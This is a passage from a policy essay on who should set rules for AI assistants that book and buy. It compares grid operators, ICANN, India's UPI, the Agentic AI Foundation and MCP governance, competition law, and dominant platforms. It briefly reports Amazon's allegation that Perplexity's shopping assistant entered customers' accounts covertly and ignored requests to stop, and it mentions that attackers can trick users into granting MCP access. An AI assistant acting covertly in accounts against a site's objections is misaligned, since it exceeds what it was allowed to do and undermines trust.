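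Bonneville's new head, Travis Kavulla, has promised to reconsider the agency's choice of market and has asked ROWE to demonstrate its independence, for instance by choosing a strong chair. The agency planned to publish a draft decision in December, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Westerners Don’t Want Their Utilities Tied To California’s Power Market, Poll Shows*. California had a good reason to loosen its control because it could lose a very large participant. A participant that size could also threaten to leave in order to get special treatment.

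ROWE's designers have tried to guard against this. Its 21 stakeholder representatives can advise the board but not overrule it. Consumer advocates and public interest groups have two seats each, and market charges will fund a separate organisation that helps consumer advocates take part. A state can withdraw its utilities without penalty. These precautions are sensible, but no serious dispute has tested them yet.

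### When the members choose the board

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in the eastern United States on a nonprofit basis. One of its governing principles is that no member or group of members should have undue influence, as PJM (2026) reminded FERC in July. Yet its members, which include power producers, utilities and large electricity users, elect its board. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Membership Elects Janet Dietrich to Board of Managers* (2026), a committee of five member representatives and three board members nominates the candidates. One of the three board members is a nonvoting chair, so the members' representatives hold five of the seven votes.

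The members used this power in 2025, when they refused to re-elect two sitting board members, as RTO Insider reported. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, since board members who displease the members can lose their jobs. But households, whose electricity bills reflect the board's decisions, have no such power to remove board members.

In July 2026 FERC's chair, Laura Swett, said PJM faced a "grave legitimacy crisis", according to *A “Grave Legitimacy Crisis” at PJM* (Altenburg, 2026). She threatened to impose reforms unless PJM's members and other stakeholders agreed on credible ones by the end of September. *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September* (Howland, 2026) reported broad support for a more independent board and more influence for the states.

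PJM's managers proposed eight reforms, which PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Outlines Governance Reforms* (2026) presented as a way to strengthen PJM's independence. Willis's *Josh Shapiro Wants Politicians' Hands on the Grid*, which sides with the companies against the state politicians, reports that one reform would have made the members' votes advisory and another would have put state appointees on the nominating committee. On 30 September the members voted on the managers' plan, a plan from consumer advocates and a plan from a group of members. They approved only the members' plan, which representatives of the states considered unsatisfactory, and adopted the detailed rules in November.

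The voting system makes it hard to take power away from the members. PJM sorts them into five sectors with equal weight, and a proposal needs two-thirds of the weighted vote. Any two sectors that vote solidly against a proposal have 40% of the vote and can block it. In this case, neither of the other plans won even a simple majority, so both would have failed without the two-thirds rule.

The World Resources Institute cites research finding that utilities' influence over some grid operators has held back reforms that would help cheaper power reach the grid, and has raised the cost of new lines. This is evidence of a harmful pattern, but not the proof of capture that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

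### ICANN and the sale of .org

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, coordinates internet names. If two people could own the same web address, browsers couldn't reliably open the right site. ICANN keeps the top level of the system consistent, including the record of who runs endings such as .com and .org. Its authority comes mostly from contracts. An organisation that wants to run one of these general endings has to accept ICANN's terms, because an ending missing from the common list is of little use.

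Until 2016 ICANN managed that list under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which could have given the job to another organization. Many governments disliked one country having this power. In 2014 the department offered to give up the power, on condition that no other government or intergovernmental body took its place. The contract lapsed on 1 October 2016.

ICANN then needed another outside check on its board, so its bylaws gave new powers to five groups acting together. One covers general endings such as .org and includes the businesses that sell names and some of their users. The others represent the managers of country endings such as .uk, the bodies that hand out numerical internet addresses, individual internet users, and governments. Together the five groups can remove directors, reject the budget, veto changes to the most important bylaws and, if four of them agree, dismiss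 the whole board. They are something like an electorate, although ordinary users are represented only through a committee that most have probably never heard of.

Three years later, a proposed sale tested ICANN's independence. A nonprofit called the Public Interest Registry runs .org, which many charities use. In November 2019 its nonprofit parent, the Internet Society, agreed to sell it to the private equity firm Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion. A few months earlier, despite overwhelming opposition in the public comments, ICANN had dropped a 10% cap on annual .org price increases. A former chief executive of ICANN was advising Ethos.

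The ban on distributing profit did not prevent this. It stops a nonprofit from paying dividends, but not from selling its business to a company that will pay them. The Internet Society could have spent the proceeds on its own good causes, while charities with .org addresses risked paying higher fees.

However, the registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of ownership. California's attorney general urged ICANN to refuse, and in April 2020 its board did, without the five groups having to compel it. The board objected to the $360 million of debt the registry would have had to carry, and to replacing a public-interest body with one bound to serve its investors.

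The adviser's old job looked bad, but it doesn't show that he influenced the decision on prices, and ICANN ultimately turned his client down. On the price decision, an independent panel found in 2022 that ICANN had broken its own bylaws in the way it removed the limit. Namecheap, a company that sells domain names, brought the case, which took almost three years and which a charity with a single .org address could hardly have pursued.

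### A neutral network with two giant apps

In India, a nonprofit runs the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which closely resembles a common interface for assistants. UPI lets people send money between bank accounts using whichever app they like, even if the recipient uses a different one. It handles more than 23 billion payments a month, almost 86% of India's digital transactions, according to Outlook Business' *PhonePe, Google Pay Combined UPI Market Share Drops Below 80%*.

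Unlike most nonprofits, its operator, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), has shareholders. They are banks, which have seats on its board but can't take its profits. NPCI is therefore more independent of the payment apps than of the banks, which also use the system. Eastern Eye's *Amazon and Meta challenge PhonePe and Google Pay's 80 per cent hold* notes that NPCI works under India's central bank, and Khaleej Times' *Big to get bigger* (2026) describes it as both operator and "quasi-regulator". NPCI also promotes its own app, BHIM, which has about 1% of the market.

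In November 2020 NPCI announced that no outside app could handle more than 30% of UPI payments, measured over three months. It gave apps already over the limit until the end of 2022 to comply, then extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and later to the end of 2026. The two largest apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, increased their combined share from 80% in 2021 to 86% in May 2024. Their combined share has since fallen, but each app is still above the limit.

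Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* gives the latest shares and explains how the cap would work. An app over the limit would have to stop accepting new users, but its existing users could keep using it. The last column below assumes that the number of payments on the two big apps stays the same while payments on the others grow.

| App | October 2024 | October 2026 | When PhonePe reaches 30% |
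|---|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 45.1% | 30.0% |
| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% | 21.2% |
| All others | 14.9% | 23.0% | 48.8% |

For that to happen, the total number of payments would have to grow by half, and the other apps would have to handle more than three times as many as they do now. If PhonePe's existing users paid more often, it would take even longer.

At the end of November, NPCI hadn't decided whether to postpone the cap again. A person familiar with the matter told Business Standard that another delay was likely unless a new fee on some payments to shops started first. The fee was meant to give smaller apps money to attract customers. ETV Bharat's *UPI MDR Rollout May Be Deferred To January 2027* (2026) reports that the UPI Steering Committee set it at 0.4% for most of the larger payments, but companies asked for more time. CIOL's *NPCI May Delay UPI Market Share Cap Amid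 MDR Uncertainty* reports that NPCI, citing the festive season, postponed the fee two days before it was due to begin.

The fee may not help the smaller apps much. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that it could bring payment apps up to $1.1 billion a year by March 2028, with about $900 million going to PhonePe and Google Pay, Khaleej Times reports. Those are the two apps NPCI wants to restrain, and they would have the most new money to spend on growing.

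PhonePe's founders object to any cap. Sameer Nigam says any competitor could sign up the 600 million Indians who don't yet use UPI. Rahul Chari says the apps are completely interchangeable, so the system doesn't depend on any one of them. But rivals say PhonePe's reach is very hard to match without help from the regulator, and they have complained to NPCI about how the dominant apps sign up users and handle their contact data.

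It is hard to tell whether NPCI has been captured by the two apps or is just reluctant to inconvenience hundreds of millions of people. Either way, a common interface under a nonprofit operator wasn't enough to keep the market open. A neutral booking format could also leave restaurants facing one or two dominant assistants, and a cap would be easier to enforce before they became dominant.

### An operator for AI assistants

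An operator for assistants would get its authority mostly from contracts. A provider might accept the operator's rules in return for access to a booking system. Such contracts work only if the operator controls something that providers need, as ICANN does. A city could give the operator control of road B, but then the operator's authority would come from the city, and the driver without an assistant would have a claim on both.

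Nobody who uses the system should control the votes on its rules. The board needs the providers' advice because they know how their assistants work, but PJM's experience suggests that they shouldn't elect it. A city that runs its own taxi fleet shouldn't appoint the board either, for the reason FERC gave in California. The best available option is probably a nominating committee in which no group has a majority. Somebody still has to choose that committee, though, and even an independent board may have to be set up by people who aren't independent. ROWE's nominating committee, for example, sent its candidates for approval to a group of volunteers that included many utilities.

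The operator needs a panel that can overturn its decisions when people challenge them, and a cheap complaints service like a utility's. Paying for consumer advocates, as ROWE suggests, would help the driver without an assistant, who can't spend three years on a case. An outside auditor should be able to inspect the full log.

A user can leave by switching to an assistant outside the scheme, if restaurants or roads still accept it. A big provider has more leverage when it threatens to leave because of the fees it brings in. Suppose the operator costs $30 million a year to run and charges each of 8 million users $3.75 a year. A provider with 60% of those users brings in $18 million. If it left and the costs stayed the same, each remaining user would have to pay about $9.38. Requiring a year's notice before leaving and keeping a reserve fund would make it somewhat easier for the board to refuse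 the provider favours.

The biggest providers, and anyone who pays to set the operator up, are therefore the most likely to capture it. To cover ROWE's start-up costs, CAISO proposed to co-sign a loan that market participants would repay through extra charges, according to *Comments on Draft Final Proposal* by CalCCA, a group of California power suppliers that had itself donated. Such donations may be harmless, but an operator for assistants would be safer with a fixed fee per booking that no provider can renegotiate. Its charter should also require an outside body's consent to any sale, as the .org registry's contract did.

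## Industry consortia

In an industry consortium, the firms that will follow the rules also write them. Members therefore have, by design, the kind of power over the board that PJM's critics see as a defect.

The main consortium for AI agents is the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, launched it on 9 December 2025, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) by Nalley, the AAIF's board chair. It started with three donated projects: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), Block's AI agent goose, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md, a standard format for giving instructions to coding agents. More than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks adopted AGENTS.md within about four months of its release, according to Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025).

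The important projects for assistants that book and buy are MCP and the later Agent2Agent (A2A). MCP standardises how an agent connects to outside tools and data, such as a restaurant's booking system. A2A standardises how agents communicate with one another. For example, a restaurant's agent can publish an "agent card" listing what it can do and how to reach it. A diner's assistant can then read the card, settle on a form of communication and ask for a table. Before A2A, developers had to write custom code for each new pairing of agents built on different frameworks, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), which announced the project's move to the foundation in August. More than 150 organisations back A2A, but backing a standard takes little effort and doesn't show how much anyone uses it.

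Nalley counted 146 members of the Agentic AI Foundation in February 2026, and the foundation reported 305 by October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). That month it also took in projects from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba (Vaughan-Nichols, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*, 2026), and it now lists ten projects. Its members include the Chinese companies Huawei and Ant Group as well as the big American companies, so its standards can spread to countries where a utility commission would have no authority.

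### What a seat costs

The Agentic AI Foundation charges these dues to organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Membership | Dues | Say in the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of eight) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | One board seat to share, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | Working groups and some committee nominations |
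| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and public bodies) | Free | Community participation, with no vote or board seat |

The platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All eight places are taken, so a company entering the market now can't buy a guaranteed seat. Meta, which makes the assistant Muse, doesn't have one.

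The foundation has named about 30 gold members. At the listed price, they would pay about $6 million in total, more than twice the $2.8 million from the eight platinum members. Power in the foundation therefore depends less on how much a group of members pays in total than on who was first to pay the $350,000 platinum fee.

Zhong Wu of Shopify, whose software runs online shops, took the gold seat in January 2026. Matt Vasey, an adviser at the Gates Foundation, joined the board in September to raise the needs of low-income countries and underserved communities (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation*). That should widen the board's view, but the people he is meant to speak for didn't choose him and can't remove him. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, joined the Agentic AI Foundation in May as an associate, so it has no vote (Linux Foundation,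 *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026).

The board has appointed a technical committee, with one person from each platinum member, to review projects that want to join. Anyone can watch its meetings. The board has also set up working groups to draft proposals, including one on commerce, which covers how agents negotiate and authorise payments. Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* lists Ilya Grigorik of Shopify as the commerce group's chair. Shopify makes its money from sellers, so a sellers' company is leading the discussion of how buyers' assistants should bargain. Shopify knows the subject well, but nobody with a vote is responsible for representing buyers.

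### Eight voters and a veto

Changes to MCP itself go to a vote of the protocol's Core Maintainers, the engineers who steer its design, rather than the board. Anyone can draft a proposal, but the protocol's guidelines normally require a working group to sponsor it first, and the author has to build a working prototype. The vote is recorded and stays open for seven days. Under the protocol's rules, more than half of all Core Maintainers must vote in favour, so abstaining doesn't help a proposal pass.

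Eight people can vote, so five have to agree. Two of the eight are Lead Maintainers, who can veto any decision and appoint or remove the other six. They are expected to explain their reasoning in public.

All eight hold their positions as individuals, and no company has a reserved place. In *Model Context Protocol Governance*, Soria Parra (2025) argued that this would help prevent capture by any single organisation. It may help, since a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the role, but maintainers still have employers. Both Lead Maintainers, MCP co-creator Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic, as does Core Maintainer Paul Carleton. Nick Cooper works for OpenAI and also sits on the foundation's board. Clare Liguori, who joined in April, works for AWS, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

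Anthropic's staff therefore need support from other companies to pass a change, but two of them can block one. The other maintainers can't abolish that veto by themselves, because only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment to the governance rules. This doesn't show that anyone has used the veto for Anthropic's benefit, and many open-source projects give one or two people the last word to keep the design coherent. Still, the safeguard against capture depends heavily on the judgement of two people.

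If the maintainers reject a proposal, its author can revise it and try again. A user harmed by an accepted proposal can complain in the project's public forum, but she has no independent panel to appeal to.

### Why firms might do it well

The people who build agents know where agents go wrong. MCP, for instance, lets an agent connect to a service it has never dealt with. Under older sign-in systems, a developer usually had to register an application with the service first, which gave the two sides some reason to trust each other. Without that step, an attacker can trick a user into granting access. A public commission would have had to hire someone who builds such systems to find this problem. Carleton explained it at a conference in 2025, Nalley reports, and the maintainers have been working on several fixes.

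Firms can also move fast. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) notes that Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and that within a year OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other big companies had made it the de facto standard. The European Union's technical standards for AI agents, by comparison, are due in 2027. The companies that write the protocol also run the most popular assistants, so it gets used. Its licence lets anyone build on it for free, including companies that never joined the consortium.

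MCP Apps, an extension that lets a service show an interactive form or chart inside a conversation, is the best evidence that rivals can work together this way. With it, a restaurant could build a single seating plan that works in several assistants. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the same users, developed the extension with the creators of an earlier project. It launched in January 2026 with support from both companies. OpenAI has since adopted it as the standard way for outside developers to build interactive features in ChatGPT, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026).

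Nalley says the foundation's neutral governance made this collaboration possible, but the dates don't fit that claim very well. *MCP Apps* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which announced the extension, dates the proposal to November 2025, so the companies had started working together before the foundation launched. They may already have been planning the foundation by then, and it may have helped them finish the extension.

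It isn't surprising that the two companies agreed on MCP Apps, because each gains from a common format as long as the other uses it too, as in the stag hunt. MCP Apps is much weaker evidence that they would agree on a conduct rule that made one of them lose users, or on an allocation rule that sent half of each company's drivers down road A.

### Cleaner inboxes, fewer ways to object

Gamba and colleagues see a risk in how quickly all this has settled. They compare four earlier technologies that were also supposed to act for their users: ad blockers, recommender systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters. In each, somebody had to make a choice that people could reasonably dispute, such as which adverts a browser should block. The choice then became part of a technical standard or a company's software, where it no longer looked like a choice. Gamba and colleagues call this depoliticization.

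Early ad blockers relied on EasyList, a set of blocking rules that volunteers maintained in public. People who disagreed with a rule could argue for a change, or copy the list and run their own version. In 2017 a consortium, the Coalition for Better Ads, published standards for which kinds of advert were unacceptable. Its founders included advertising trade associations, publishers and Google, which was the largest seller of the adverts the standards covered. The consortium surveyed consumers first, but it gave no formal place to consumer groups or to the EasyList volunteers, and it had no independent review. From 2019 Google's browser, Chrome, enforced the standards for all its users.

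Volunteers once did much of the work against spam as well. From the late 1990s they ran shared lists of internet addresses known for sending it. The criteria were fairly open, and a listed sender could ask to be removed. The lists were sometimes unfair, cutting off a whole region or internet provider to stop a few abusers. Then spammers began sending from large networks of hijacked home computers, and the big email companies responded with filters trained on vast amounts of their own customers' mail. Those filters scaled better, but a sender isn't told why a message failed to arrive. M3AAWG, the main industry forum on spam, restricts its membership and doesn't publish its proceedings.

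Email got better for most people, with much less spam in inboxes at the major providers than in the mid-2000s. Over the same period, the organised ability to challenge the filters collapsed. This is the paper's most important finding because it means user satisfaction is poor evidence that a rule-setter is legitimate.

Something similar could happen with bookings. If restaurant sites shared a secret score for how trustworthy each assistant was, and turned away those with low scores, most diners might be pleased that their bookings went through faster. But a small company whose assistant had scored badly by mistake would lose its customers without learning why, and the satisfied diners would have no reason to complain on its behalf.

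Gamba and colleagues draw three conditions from the four histories. Outsiders must be able to see enough to judge what the technology is doing. They need some infrastructure of their own to act on that knowledge. And the body in charge must give people a formal way to challenge it.

| Technology | Could outsiders see enough? | Could they run an alternative? | Could they formally object? |
|---|---|---|---|
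| Ad blockers | Yes | Yes, until Chrome limited its extensions | Yes, until the Coalition's standards displaced the lists |
| Spam filters | Yes, then no | Yes, but it stopped being enough | Yes, then only inside a closed forum |
| Robo-advisers | Only after EU regulation | No | Yes, through regulators |
| Recommender systems | No | No | No |

Even with a regulator, the conditions are hard to maintain. EU rules made robo-advisers reveal how they assessed a customer's attitude to risk. The companies complied, but kept much of their discretion by designing the questionnaires and choosing the default investments. New disclosure rules for recommender systems have produced plenty of documents but no organised group able to act on them.

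The Agentic AI Foundation only partly meets the conditions. The MCP project publishes its design discussions, and anyone can run their own software using the protocol. But companies host most agents themselves, decide which services those agents may connect to, and are the only ones who can read the agents' activity records. Gamba and colleagues would give user groups a formal place in the foundation and let them challenge protocol changes on the grounds that they harm users. They would also make the foundation publish its decisions on budgets and membership, and open agents' records to outside auditors.

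MCP got a board of large companies barely a year after its release. EasyList had run for five years before its first big commercial compromise, and the volunteer spam lists for eight before M3AAWG, so MCP's users had no comparable period in which to organise as a community. Proponents of such a community think there is still time because the protocol is young.

### How well the comparison holds

Gamba and colleagues describe the board as made up of platinum members, but it also has an elected gold seat. The omission makes little difference, since one gold representative can't outvote eight platinum ones, and the first gold representative came from another large company. The Gates Foundation's arrival after the paper came out matters a little more.

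They also overstate the board's power when they write that membership tier decides the outcome of MCP proposals. A company's tier determines whether it is guaranteed a seat on the board, but the Core Maintainers decide on proposals, and a company can't buy a place among them. Whether this arrangement is better for users is debatable, because it gives two employees of one member a veto.

The larger weakness is the method. Gamba and colleagues picked the four cases themselves, aiming for a range from lasting community control to none at all, and derived the three conditions from those cases, so the same cases can't also test the conditions. Four cases are also few enough for several explanations to fit. Spam filtering may have ended up with a few large companies simply because filters trained on more mail worked better, and the paper leaves open whether that improvement required losing the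 ability to object. Ad blocking is stronger evidence that filters can work well without that loss. An independent blocker that uses the community lists still works fully on Firefox, and it blocks far more advertising than Chrome does under the Coalition's standards.

A fair test would take a new set of consortia, including some that outsiders consider successful, and check whether the three conditions predicted which ones stayed open to challenge. Regardless of the result, or of what happened with spam, the foundation's rules give users no guaranteed vote and no appeal.

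### Putting end users first

Older internet bodies have at least said that users should come first. In 2020 the Internet Architecture Board, a group of senior engineers, published RFC 8890, *The Internet Is for End Users*, by Mark Nottingham. It recommends that protocol designers favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties, such as network operators or software companies. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) depends on dues from its members, including companies, but Gamba and colleagues point out that it also ranks users above the people who write web pages and those who build browsers.

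RFC 8890 uses the web browser as its example of software that stands between a person and a website and limits what the site can do to that person. An AI assistant could do the same. Suppose restaurants asked for a protocol that required every assistant to reveal the highest price its user would pay. The requirement would save both sides time, and the price might look like an ordinary technical field in a message. Engineers following RFC 8890 would have to ask how the field would affect diners, and would probably leave it out.

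The document's main audience is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which charges no membership fee and lets anyone take part. Like MCP's maintainers, its participants act as individuals, and many work for large technology companies. But people who think an IETF decision is wrong can appeal it through several levels, in some cases up to the board of a separate organisation. MCP could adopt a similar appeals process without losing its engineers' expertise.

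A promise to put users first doesn't help much when the conflict is between users. RFC 8890 acknowledges that users' needs can conflict and that engineers have no special insight into what is good for users. It clearly favors a diner over a restaurant's data department, but it doesn't settle which of two drivers gets road B when both want it, as an allocation rule must.

### What rivals may agree on

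A consortium that tried to set rules for how AI assistants coordinate would run into competition law. When rival companies meet to agree on rules, competition authorities worry that they may also agree to stop competing. The authorities usually accept common formats, because these let more companies into a market, but they are much stricter about agreements on prices or on who gets which customers.

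The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors set four conditions under which a standard is normally acceptable. Everyone in the affected market must be able to take part in setting it, and the procedure must be transparent. The standard must be available to all on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and compliance must be voluntary. A standard that misses one of these conditions isn't automatically illegal, but the companies must then assess its actual effect on competition.

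MCP's public process and free licence fit this description fairly well. The last condition would be a problem for a limit on booking queries, because providers that didn't have to obey the limit could free-ride on those that did. The easiest route through the guidelines is therefore available only to rules that need little enforcement.

Some binding conduct rules should still be safe. An agreement not to make phantom bookings takes away nothing that customers would miss. An agreed limit of 20 queries an hour is less clearly safe, because assistants compete partly on persistence. The providers would need to show that the limit kept booking sites working and didn't just stop a persistent newcomer from getting better results.

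Allocation rules are the most dangerous, even when they improve traffic. In the two-road example, five providers each serve 20 of the 100 drivers. The city admits cars to road B only if they have one of its 50 daily places. The providers agree to split these places equally, so each gets 10 and every driver averages 45 minutes. If a sixth company then launches a better assistant and attracts two drivers from each of the others, it has no places to offer them.

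| | Drivers | Places on road B | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five original providers | 18 | 10 | 43.3 min |
| The new provider | 10 | 0 | 60 min |

The average across all 100 drivers is still 45 minutes, so a traffic engineer would see nothing wrong. But a driver who switches to the better assistant now spends nearly 17 minutes longer on the road each morning, so few will switch. The original five companies have written a rule that looks like traffic management but protects them from competition. Giving turns to drivers instead of companies would avoid this, but the five have no reason to prefer it.

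EU law prohibits competitors from sharing "markets or sources of supply" when this restricts competition. Providers of AI assistants would come close to a textbook violation if they agreed which of them could book which restaurants. In the United States, courts normally hold an agreement between rivals to divide up customers illegal without considering its benefits, and prosecutors can treat it as a crime.

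A scheme for taking turns on a public road is harder to classify, since nobody sells the places and most trips get shorter. In the EU, the providers could argue that the benefits justify the restriction. They would have to show that consumers get a fair share of those benefits, that nothing less restrictive would work, and that enough competition remains. Under the 2023 guidelines, they could count some benefits to the wider public if their own customers are among those who gain. For example, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. This rule wouldn't obviously cover drivers without an assistant, who aren't customers of any provider and have lost access to road B. The companies would have to judge all this for themselves and risk a heavy fine if they got it wrong, which is enough reason for most of them to avoid allocation.

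### Packing the meeting

Competition law also protects outsiders from abuse of a consortium's procedures. The leading American case, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), concerned the pipes that hold electrical wiring in buildings. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. The code allowed steel pipes, and in 1980 Indian Head, which made plastic ones, proposed that it allow those too.

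One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a majority at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel pipes, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied alone supplied 155, including its staff and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on their memberships and expenses. The proposal lost by 394 to 390.

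Allied hadn't broken the association's rules. It argued that the campaign had the same protection as lobbying a legislature, because governments routinely turned the code into law. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a legislature answers to the public, while many of the association's members had a financial interest in keeping a competitor out. The Court held that companies may try to persuade a private standards body with evidence, but can't count on immunity if they fill the room with voters who share their commercial interest. A jury had put Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, which American competition law triples.

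Few capture cases have such clear evidence of intent and effect. A company would struggle to use the same tactic on MCP, because new members don't get a vote on the protocol and the Lead Maintainers choose who does. This guards against a company filling a meeting with its own voters, but leaves the protocol vulnerable to whoever controls the choice of voters. The case also shows the limits of suing, since a homeowner who wanted cheaper pipes could hardly have spent years in court.

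### Permission from a state

Private firms in the United States can sometimes get immunity from federal competition law if a state wants them to restrict competition. Since 1980, the Supreme Court has required that the state have a clear policy of replacing competition with regulation and that it actively supervise what the firms do.

Firms still need supervision when they are given an official title. In North Carolina, practising dentists held most seats on the state board that regulated dentistry. When people who weren't dentists began whitening teeth at lower prices, the board sent them letters ordering them to stop. The board claimed immunity as a state agency. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by competitors in the market it regulates needs supervision as much as a private association does, and that this board had none.

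A state could therefore authorise a consortium of assistant providers to share out road B under supervised self-regulation. For the providers to be protected, the Court requires a supervisor who examines the substance of a decision, can veto or change it, and doesn't compete in the market. An official would have to look at the sixth company's empty row and decide whether it was acceptable before the five providers could safely divide the 50 places among themselves.

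## Dominant platforms

Competition law restrains rival companies that agree to divide road B among themselves. A single company that already serves most of the drivers doesn't need an agreement, because it can change its terms or software overnight and so impose a new rule on everyone who depends on it.

A company can dominate by supplying most of the assistants, or by owning the place where assistants act. A dominant supplier decides how its assistants behave everywhere, so if it wants half of its users on road A, it can change its software. The owner of a shop, a booking site or a messaging app decides which assistants may use it, including those its rivals built. In June 2026, for example, the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival assistants back into WhatsApp, and in September Amazon shut Meta's own assistant, Muse, out of its shop.

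### Rules without a vote

The simplest way for a platform to make a rule is to write it into its terms. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves by including a short text in the requests they send to its site, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. Anyone who builds a shopping assistant has to follow this rule or do without Amazon.

Platforms also set rules that never appear in their terms. If holding down a button on a phone opens the maker's own assistant, many people will use that one, even if the settings menu offers others. The order in which a platform serves assistants can matter just as much. If a booking site shows new tables to its own assistant five seconds before any other, that could decide who eats at a twelve-seat restaurant, even though the terms exclude no one.

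A platform can also build its rules into the assistant, as Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) point out in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. Resy could block the Israeli investor's account only after catching his assistant. With an assistant built to follow the platform's rules, there are no violations to catch, and the user may never learn about a rule she could have objected to.

Google's Chrome browser shows how a company can set rules through a technical interface. Under Chrome's old system for extensions, an ad blocker could inspect each request a web page made and use its own code to decide whether to block it. Under the newer system, Manifest V3, the ad blocker mostly gives Chrome a list of rules in advance and Chrome does the blocking. Google limited how many rules a list could hold and what they could express. Google, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, argued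 that extensions would be safer and faster if they didn't have to read everything a user loads.

Developers and privacy groups objected for years. Google delayed the change and raised some of the limits, then turned off the old extensions for ordinary users in 2024 and 2025. The popular blocker uBlock Origin stopped working in Chrome, where its developer now offers a less capable version. The immediate effect on ad blocking seems smaller than critics feared. *Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared old and new versions of several ad blockers and found no significant loss of blocking. But developers lost some independence, because if they need a technique Chrome doesn't support, they now have to wait for Google to add it.

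### Ninety drivers in a hundred

The best argument for letting a dominant provider coordinate its users is that the congestion they cause mostly delays the provider's own users. Suppose one provider serves 90 of the 100 drivers in the two-road example, and the other ten always take road B. The provider minimizes its users' total travel time by sending 45 down each road. Road B then carries 55 cars and takes 33 minutes.

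If the provider moved one more user from A to B, she would save 26.4 minutes. But its 45 users already on B would lose 0.6 minutes each, or 27 minutes in all, so the provider leaves her on A. A provider with only two users would move her, because its other user would lose at most 0.6 minutes.

The average trip across all 100 drivers takes 45.15 minutes, nine seconds longer than the best possible average. Nobody had to vote, sign a contract or set up a commission. The ten outsiders have the shortest trips.

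A dominant provider could also reduce the number of requests to booking sites. If 300 users each have an assistant that checks a restaurant 200 times an hour, the booking site receives 60,000 requests an hour. One provider could check 200 times on behalf of all 300. It would then have to choose who gets the table, and a company that sells paid tiers, as Meta does with Muse, might be tempted to favour subscribers. The provider would also have no reason to leave a table for people who book by phone.

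A platform owner has its own reason to make good rules. For example, phantom bookings drive restaurants away from a booking site, so the site gains by banning them. It can enforce the ban by refusing tables to assistants that break it.

Either kind of platform can act fast. Amazon began blocking Muse twelve days after Meta launched it on 8 September 2026, whereas the European Commission took about eight months to order Meta to reverse its WhatsApp rule. Speed helps when assistants are flooding a site, but it also lets a platform impose a bad rule quickly.

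### Whose permission an assistant needs

A platform owner's power to keep assistants out depends partly on whether courts will back it. The main test so far is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of entering customers' accounts covertly and ignoring repeated requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

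Amazon used federal and California anti-hacking laws to challenge an AI assistant's access to customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from those accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought the user's permission wasn't enough because Amazon hadn't given its own.

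On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban without deciding whether an assistant always needs both permissions. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's own machine and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon's directly. The court therefore held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant as her tool. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court as adding that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing.

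The ruling is narrow. The court said the answer could change if an assistant had more autonomy, or if the AI company's own servers contacted the website. Muse runs on a virtual machine with its own browser, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*, so Meta may not be able to rely on the court's reasoning. In comments added to the blog post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman points out that the court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

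On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and in it Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). By 1 December a judge had dismissed part of the complaint but let Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon may yet persuade a court that an assistant needs its permission. In the meantime, Amazon can use technical blocks, as it did with Muse.

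### What the customers agreed to

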